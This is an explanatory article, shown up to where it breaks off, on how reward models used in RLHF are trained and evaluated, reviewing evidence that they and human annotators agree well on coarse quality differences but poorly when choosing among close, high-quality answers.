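# Reward models at the top of the ranking: agreement on coarse quality, disagreement among the best answers

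## What is a reward model, and what are coarse and fine preferences?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would like that answer. Developers train reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and a large language model can produce far more answers than any team could read. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use it to score the remaining answers. This is part of a broader method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

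The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it nearly inevitable that the proxy will be imperfect. Its accuracy depends on which answers it has to separate. Reward models usually score a good answer above a bad one, and people mostly agree with that ranking. There is much less agreement about which of several good answers is best. This limitation matters because developers mostly use the scores to find or reinforce the highest-scoring answers, rather than to weed out bad ones.

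### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. A developer samples two or more answers to the same prompt from a language model and asks a person which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual scales. One has five points, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and the other has eight points and no tie. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected", so strong and slight preferences look the same in the data. Meta's Llama 2 team kept some of this information by requiring a larger difference in score where annotators had reported a larger difference in quality, but the Llama 3 team dropped the extra term after seeing diminishing returns. Lambert also points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown,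 and both answers may be wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this procedure at scale for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 training prompts produced many comparisons. Other developers build their pairs from ratings. With UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, they usually pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it pairs the best answer with the second best only some of the time.

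To get from pairs to scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer *i* has a hidden quality $r_i$, and that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer *i* to answer *j* depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the two qualities are equal. The quality gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds in favour of the better answer, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 3 means about 20 to 1.

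The reward model's job is to estimate these hidden qualities. A developer takes a pretrained language model and adds a small output layer that converts its internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. Training then minimises the following loss over all the pairs, where *x* is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and σ the logistic function:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

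The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the rejected answer scores 1 point higher. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard method, with labels from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. Because the loss doesn't set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. For the same reason, a score of 4 on one prompt and 3 on another need not mean that the first answer is better, which is why much of the evidence on reward models concerns rankings within a prompt.

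*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) observes that the Bradley–Terry model is widespread in RLHF despite several well-documented problems. One limitation is that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of one number per answer can reproduce their choices. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems to be how the field treats it.

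### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling. The system draws *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which run extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

Selecting answers this way still changes the distribution of answers that users see. Researchers measure the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give the standard formula for best-of-*n*, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. It gives 0.64 for *n* = 4, 1.84 for *n* = 16, and about 8.4 for *n* = 12,500, the largest *n* they had the resources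 to test. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the original model.

The other main use is reinforcement learning, which does change the model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can wander a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for distance:

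$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that copy. The penalty is there partly to limit over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

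Zhang and colleagues start from the exact solution to this objective, in which the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers to the same prompt differ in score by β, training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by about 2.7. If they differ by 3β, the factor is about 20. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. Reinforcement learning with a small β behaves much like picking the top-scoring answer, while a larger β keeps the probabilities closer to their original values.

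### AI judges and rubrics

A reward model is one kind of evaluator. Another is an AI judge, a general language model whose prompt contains judging instructions, the question and the candidate answers. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat assistants. Under its instructions, the judge should consider factors such as accuracy, depth and creativity, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. A developer can use these verdicts to train a reward model or use them directly in place of one.

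AI judges are attractive because they cost less. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more in 2026, and one from an AI judge at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This difference matters a good deal when agreement between judges is used as evidence of accuracy. Random noise averages out as a developer collects more judgements, but a bias that two AI judges share does not, and it makes them agree more often without making either more accurate.

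A rubric breaks the judgement into a checklist of weighted criteria. For a prompt that lists a patient's symptoms, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving heavy weight to naming the correct diagnosis and recognising an emergency, and light weight to mentioning the usual treatment. A second language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. With weights of 5, 5 and 1, an answer that meets the first two criteria but omits the treatment scores 10/11, or 0.91.

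Any two answers that meet every criterion score exactly 1, however much they differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an excellent answer and a merely great one can easily tie. An ordinary reward model almost never produces a tie because it outputs a number with many decimal places, though those decimals may not carry any information. Some rubrics include criteria for finer differences. One that Lambert reprints, for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit, has five hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and so on) and five looser principles, including clarity and engaging language. Once every candidate passes the hard rules, the looser principles decide the winner, and graders have the most room to disagree about those.

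### Coarse and fine distinctions

The Bradley–Terry formula describes precisely how easy or hard a comparison is. Suppose two evaluators work from the same hidden qualities and choose independently. If each picks the better answer with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The last column rescales that agreement so that coin-tossing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

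| Quality gap | Better answer wins | Two evaluators agree | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50.5% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A coarse distinction is a judgement between answers that lie far apart on this scale, as in the top row. A fine distinction is a judgement between answers that lie close together. The same evaluator makes both by the same standards. They differ only in the size of the gap, with no border between them. Two terrible answers can be as close together as two superb ones, but the fine distinctions that matter for selection are mostly among the best answers, because those are the ones still being considered.

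Agreement falls faster than accuracy as the gap narrows. At a gap of 1, each evaluator picks the better answer almost three times in four, but they agree with each other only about three times in five. At a gap of 0.2, both accuracy and agreement are little better than chance. Neither evaluator is mistaken about what counts as quality, so low agreement on close pairs is not, by itself, evidence that anyone is judging badly. The unit of the scale also depends on how noisy the evaluators are. The same difference between two answers could be 0.2 for a hurried annotator and 2 for a specialist with an hour to spare.

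*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains what this implies for testing AI judges. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of that comparison by exactly the size of the quality gap. A reversal is therefore strong evidence of error when the two answers are far apart in quality and little evidence when they are close, but the usual measures of agreement count both cases equally.

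The same average agreement rate can therefore come from very different sets of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Under the table's assumptions, that would happen if every pair had a gap of about 1.6, or if 55% of the pairs had a gap of 3 and the other 45% had a gap of 0.2. In the second case, the labellers would agree nine times in ten on the first group and be close to guessing on the rest.

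Brocai and Becker show something similar by simulation. They built artificial judges that all matched the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. When more of the errors fell on distant pairs, the judges' rankings resembled the true ranking much less. Brocai and Becker conclude that distant pairs deserve most of the attention. This is persuasive for ranking a whole field, but it does not apply to choosing a single winner, where the weak candidates drop out early and the close pairs at the top decide the result. They partly concede this, noting that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as leaderboards fill up with systems of nearly equal strength.

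### Measuring agreement

Researchers report agreement in several ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which an evaluator puts the human-preferred answer first. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two orderings match and ignores the size of the scores. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between evaluators or random error. Chance-corrected agreement, commonly measured by Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, subtracts the agreement that guessing alone would produce, as in the last column of the table above.

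All of these can be high while two evaluators disagree about the winner. Suppose they score four answers to one prompt like this:

| Answer | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson and intraclass correlations between the two evaluators are both 0.98, and the rank correlation is 0.8. The evaluators agree on the order of five of the six pairs, or 0.67 after correction for chance. But a best-of-4 system would send the user answer A if it used evaluator 1 and answer B if it used evaluator 2. Adding a fifth answer that both evaluators ranked last would raise the rank correlation to 0.9, but they would still disagree about which answer is best. If C and D were removed, the correlation between the evaluators would be −1.

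The disagreement is harmless to the user if A and B are equally good. But if evaluator 2 puts B first because B is longer, the same error can recur across many prompts, and a model trained on those scores will learn to write longer answers. The correlations are the same in both cases, so the question is whether high average agreement between evaluators, or between an evaluator and people, is a reason to trust the top-ranked answer.

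## How often do people agree about which answer is better?

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers typically agree on which is better 65% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Reward models learn from these choices, so disagreement between people limits how well any model can predict those choices.

The limit on how often a reward model can match individual people's choices is usually somewhat higher than the rate at which two people agree. If 80% of people prefer answer A, a model that picks A will match 80% of them, although two people will agree only 68% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual label 73% of the time if the labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% of the time if they were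 split in the same proportion on every pair. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labellers, which may already be close to the limit.

### Agreement rates in preference datasets

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports one of the early measurements of how often people agree. Its 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions. Two judges agreed 63% of the time when "tie" was an allowed verdict, and 81% of the time with ties excluded. The figures for follow-up questions were similar, at 67% and 82%. Correcting for chance agreement, which is 33% with three verdicts and 50% with two, lowers the first pair of figures to about 0.45 and 0.62.

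Dropping ties also cut the number of comparisons by a third, from 721 to 479. At least one judge had found each of the dropped pairs too close to call, so the 81% describes the easier pairs. Many of the pairs also required only coarse distinctions, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which won no more than about 15% of its comparisons in any category. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports similar raw agreement for MT-Bench's human judges, 82.7%, but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8.

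Agreement rates in other datasets are similar. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the training group did, even though OpenAI had screened only the training group. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, has four annotations per pair, and its annotators spent about three minutes on each. They agreed 67.0% of the time on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. The student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons.

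Annotators also seem to agree more often on whether an answer is acceptable than on which of two answers is better. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) measured both on the same 119 examples. Two annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Their agreement on which of two answers was better was 72%, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie. Some of that difference may be due to chance, though. If two annotators each accepted 80% of answers at random, they would agree 68% of the time.

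### Easy pairs, hard pairs and stated confidence

In OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers, who had drafted the labelling instructions themselves, agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. They agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries sampled from a single model after reinforcement learning. Best-of-*n* sampling requires this second, harder kind of comparison because all its candidates come from one model.

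Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons that the researchers discussed, so some of the original disagreement must have come from details that one of them had missed or weighed differently. Discussion can also produce agreement through persuasion or politeness, so the 95% probably overstates how many pairs have a clear winner. The MT-Bench study found a similar but smaller effect. When judges saw a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

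Taking the most common label from three labellers, instead of a single label, also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons, to get as many comparisons as possible.

Published agreement rates are seldom split by how strongly annotators said they preferred an answer, but the summarisation labellers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each labeller, the researchers found the confidence level above which they expected agreement with their own choices as researchers to average 80%, compared with about 73% for the whole training set. Stated confidence therefore helps predict agreement, but some disagreement remains even when confidence is high. Reward models still trained better with the less confident labels than without them.

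### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

Most preference datasets have too few annotators per item to show how opinion divides. If a population is evenly split between two answers, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous one time in four. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 independent judgements per item. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 real prompts with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For 50 of these prompts, annotators rated 15 answers per prompt on a five-point scale and compared 10 pairs of answers. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons, a total of 31,250 annotations.

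Jiang and colleagues measure the spread of opinion with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of annotators who choose option *k*. The entropy is zero if all 25 make the same choice. With two options, a 24–1 vote gives 0.24 bits and a 13–12 vote gives almost 1 bit. In Infinity-Chat the entropies tend to be high, and on some pairs the annotators split almost evenly among all the options.

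High entropy doesn't always mean disagreement about the winner. Annotators could state a strong or a weak preference. If 13 strongly prefer A and 12 weakly prefer A, entropy calculated over those options is again close to 1, although everyone picked A. Jiang and colleagues also use a measure that ignores strength: one minus the more popular answer's share of the votes, with each tie counted as half a vote for that answer. This measure gives almost the same score to a pair that splits annotators 13–12 (0.48) as to a pair that all 25 call a tie (0.50).

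Average ratings have the same problem, because Jiang and colleagues observe that they can be close together even when annotators prefer different answers. Suppose half of the annotators give A five points and B three, and the other half do the reverse. Both answers average four, just as they would if everyone gave each answer four points. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward model should treat such answers as comparably good, and they find that reward models and AI judges track human ratings less well on contested answers. Equal scores seem right as a summary of average approval, but if users really are split this way, half of them would clearly have preferred the answer they did not get.

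### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind *Chasing the Tail*) looks for the causes of disagreement in two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer separately, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who train on it see less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

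Many of these conflicts were between strong preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, different annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

Zhang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

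| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
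| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is underspecified. One answer describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable interpretations. Style accounts for the largest share of the disagreements. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Sensible people could prefer either answer.

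In one of the refusal examples, the user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other starts to list some. The errors class covers mistakes that an annotator can miss or think unimportant. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and an answer wrongly offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers.

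Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement therefore reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. The table supports the view that mistakes in the answers cause a minority of disagreements (14% and 24%). It is weaker evidence that annotators made few mistakes, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs. Two answers may differ in length, for example, when the annotator actually chose one because of a careless reading. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Still, verbosity appears in about two-fifths of the diverging pairs, which is hard to dismiss as random noise.

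### Two committees, one conference

Scientific peer reviewers also disagree, even though they are experts and spend much longer on each decision than people who compare AI answers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%), and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

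Cortes and Lawrence then split each reviewer's score into parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

The score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* is the sum of a quality that reviewers agree on ($f_i$), that reviewer's leniency ($b_j$), and an opinion of the paper that other reviewers do not share ($\epsilon_{ij}$). The estimated variances are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so once leniency is removed, about half of the variation in scores comes from the individual reviewer's opinion.

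*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 repeat, which covered 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%, compared with 35% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate. The researchers also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. The last column below gives the figure for random decisions, 100% minus the acceptance rate.

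| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | If decisions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All accepted papers except the weakest posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Accepted papers and the strongest rejected ones | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The committees' decisions were 35% better than random at the actual threshold and only 8% better at the most selective one. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25. They had 3 in common, compared with about 1 expected from random selection. These numbers are small, and the organisers also considered how broadly a paper would appeal, so the overlap doesn't measure agreement on quality alone. But the committees clearly agreed less about the few winners than about which papers to accept.

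Agreement between committees doesn't show that their choices were good, so Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citations seven years later, on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers identified poor papers well but struggled to identify good ones.

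The second half of that conclusion has more support than the first. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations, and the most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and a narrow range of scores would weaken the correlation among accepted papers. The results point in the same direction as the chatbot evidence, but they don't show that reviewers reliably catch bad work.

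### Three explanations for a split vote

The 2021 organisers asked the senior reviewers in charge of papers with conflicting decisions to explain the conflict. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in the remaining 7% they thought the other committee was right. Preference data similarly mixes near ties, real disagreements and mistakes, and a 13–12 vote between two chatbot answers could come from any of them.

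Sometimes annotators cannot tell which answer is better, and many would reverse their verdict if they saw the same pair a week later. The answers may really be equally good, in which case either will do. Answers are likely to be nearly equal when they all come from one model. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models and measured how similar they were in meaning. In 79% of cases the average similarity was above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. At other times one answer is better but the difference is hard to spot, such as a flaw in a proof, and more time or a specialist would settle the matter.

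When annotators differ in taste, each would probably give the same verdict again, so collecting more labels measures the split more precisely but doesn't produce a consensus. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this kind of split. If 60% of people firmly prefer the short answer and 40% firmly prefer the long one, the model assigns a quality gap of 0.4 in favour of the short answer, the same gap it would assign if everyone found the short answer slightly better and chose it 60% of the time.

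When a prompt is unclear, annotators with the same tastes may still disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to infer what the user had meant and to skip prompts that were very unclear. Skipping keeps the worst cases out of the training data, but users still send such prompts. Even a larger or more careful panel couldn't determine whether the person who typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" wanted a command prompt, so the system would have to ask the user.

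## How well do reward models track people when answers are close in quality?

Reward models do much worse when two answers are close in quality, and an average benchmark score can hide this almost completely. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled better in a pair. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top models reach 94% on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2. These scores look very good because two people comparing chatbot answers typically agree only 65% to 80% of the time.

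### What the headline scores measure

Roughly estimated with the Bradley–Terry model, even a reward model whose scores equalled the true qualities would match 94% of individual people's choices only at a quality gap of about 2.75. To score 94% on pairs with smaller gaps, it would need to be tested against labels more reliable than one person's choice. Benchmark builders have a good reason to pick clear-cut pairs, since they need labels they can trust, but this makes the test mostly one of coarse distinctions.

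A reward model can also have a high average and still do poorly on any close pairs in the benchmark. If 90% of the pairs are easy and a model gets 98% of them right, it can score 58% on the remaining 10% and still average 94%.

A score of 94% does not mean that the model will match 94% of people's choices. *RMB* reports a test in which three annotators compared a sample of pairs from RewardBench. They agreed with the benchmark's labels on 74.8% of helpfulness pairs, 72.4% of pairs in a subset designed to be hard, and 89.1% of harmlessness pairs. The best reward models therefore seem to match RewardBench's labels more often than people do. Perhaps the labels record real flaws that the annotators missed, or perhaps the models have learned regularities in how the pairs were built. The harmlessness pairs are also fairly coarse, because they compare a refusal with a harmful answer rather than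 two harmless answers.

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team reported its reward models' accuracy by how much better its annotators had rated the chosen answer. The models did well on pairs marked "significantly better" but only slightly better than chance on pairs marked "negligibly better". Few benchmarks since then have reported accuracy this way, although it only requires keeping the strength of each preference.

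### Close and contested answers in Infinity-Chat

Jiang and colleagues ran a more recent test on Infinity-Chat, where each item has 25 human judgements. They compared those judgements with scores from six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, two AI judges (GPT-4o and Prometheus), each under two sets of instructions, and 56 language models. The language models' scores came from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model, rather than from asking the models to judge.

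For each of the 500 pairs of answers, Jiang and colleagues calculated the difference between the two scores, then correlated these differences with the differences in human preference. They then ranked the pairs by how many annotators had called the two answers similar in quality, and recalculated the correlation on the closest 95%, 90% and so on down to 60%. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the evaluators.

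| Evaluator | All 500 pairs | Closest 80% | Closest 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-RM (reward model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (reward model) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, judging overall quality | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
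| GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B (perplexity) | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Most of the correlations fall as the answers in a pair get closer in quality. The best reward model loses half of its correlation, and one of the Skywork models loses nearly all of it. The evidence that GPT-4o declines is weaker, because with 300 pairs the standard error of a correlation is about 0.06, as large as GPT-4o's whole decline on overall quality. Any evaluator's correlation would also fall somewhat, because correlations shrink when the range of quality narrows.

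The first column is arguably the more surprising one. These reward models do very well on RewardBench, but on open-ended prompts most of them track human preferences weakly, even with the easy pairs included. Perplexity scores from all 56 language models had correlations with human preferences between 0.31 and 0.46 on the full set, and most of the reward models fell below that range. Training on preferences apparently gave these reward models little advantage in judging metaphors and mottos, where their training data may have few clear winners.

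Jiang and colleagues also looked at answers that divide opinion. They took 750 individual answers, each with 25 ratings on a five-point scale, and used the entropy of those ratings to select the most contested. Tulu-3-8B-RM's correlation with the average rating was 0.46 on all 750 answers, 0.32 on the 123 most contested and 0.20 on the 75 most contested. The figures for GPT-4o judging overall quality were 0.43, 0.37 and 0.38, a smaller drop. The correlations on the smallest subsets, with 15 to 45 answers, are too noisy to mean much.

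An average rating can hide disagreement between raters, so low correlations on contested answers are partly a limitation of using one score for everyone. That limitation is a weaker excuse for low correlations on answers that are close in quality but that raters agree about.

These two tests show that reward models with good benchmark results can be poor at ranking answers that people rate about equally, which they have to do at the top of a ranking. Neither test isolates the best answers, since two answers close in quality can both be mediocre.

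### Why the best of several is harder to find

In best-of-*n* sampling, a reward model picks the best answer only if it scores that answer above every other candidate. The top candidates also get closer in quality as *n* grows. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4 answers beats the runner-up by 0.73 standard deviations on average. With 16 answers the average lead falls to 0.48, and with 100 it falls to 0.36.

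*RMB* was an early attempt to measure this directly. It collected answers from 14 language models of widely varying strength to about 3,200 real prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote criteria for each prompt, then used them to score each answer out of five. *RMB* used these scores to make pairs of answers, leaving out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more. It also made lists with one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser. The results below are for models from 2023 and 2024.

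| Evaluator | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 62.7% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 53.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.6% | 48.0% | 67.1% | 49.1% |

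Every model in the table does worse on lists than on pairs, usually by 13 to 25 percentage points, and pairwise accuracy doesn't reliably predict the size of the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral are within a point of each other on harmlessness pairs but 19 points apart on harmlessness lists. RMB also tested reward models with best-of-*n* sampling on other benchmarks, and found that list results predicted performance there better than pair results did.

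Still, the lists are easier than real best-of-*n* selection in one way. A winner only needs a higher GPT-4 score than two other answers to the prompt, so it may be the third or fourth best answer. Because the 14 language models range from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, many of the losers are probably much worse than the winner. The labels are also imperfect. People agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs, so some of the reward models' apparent errors may be errors by GPT-4.

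In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) removed most of the difference in general quality between answers. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had strong language models write four answers that differ in style (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure). They checked that the mathematical and coding answers were correct and filtered out poor ones. For each remaining answer, they had a language model write a new prompt that only that answer of the four suits. One task asks for a definition of armed robbery. Its short, highly formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and its long, casual answer with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

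Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and AI judges. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the suitable answer above an unsuitable one 70% of the time, and above all three unsuitable ones 49% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. On the four-answer test, it did best on chat prompts (56%) and worst on reasoning prompts (42%), where all four answers are correct and differ only in presentation.

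The fall from 70% accuracy on pairs to 49% on sets of four is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, so it reflects the already poor pairwise accuracy rather than a second failure. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that got each one right 70% of the time would get all three right 34% of the time. They are not independent, because the same winning answer appears in all three, and a high score for that answer helps in every comparison. If each answer's score includes a separate, normally distributed error, 70% accuracy on pairs implies about 47% accuracy on sets of four, slightly below the model's 49%.

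An AI judge's accuracy also depends on whether it ranks the answers together or scores them one at a time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 58% of pairs and 37% of sets right when ranking, but 44% and 20% when scoring, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because separate scores often tie, and ties count as failures on the test.

RMGAP only partly tests fine distinctions, though. Its four styles are deliberately very different, and each prompt states or implies which one the user wants, so a careful person would probably find many of the choices easy. The low scores suggest that reward models give too much weight to a general idea of a good answer and too little to what the prompt asks for. This is a different weakness from being unable to separate two nearly equal answers, but both mean that when all the candidates are competent, the top-scoring one is often not the one the user would have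 wanted.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

All of the tests so far assume that one answer is better. Often there is no better answer, and a reward model should then give both the same score. Viswanathan and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, argue that researchers should measure the two abilities separately. They suppose that the answers to a prompt fall into classes, and that all the answers in a class are equally good. Write *u* for an answer's class, *r* for its score and ε for a tolerance, the largest difference in score that counts as a tie. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt:

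$$\text{Discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

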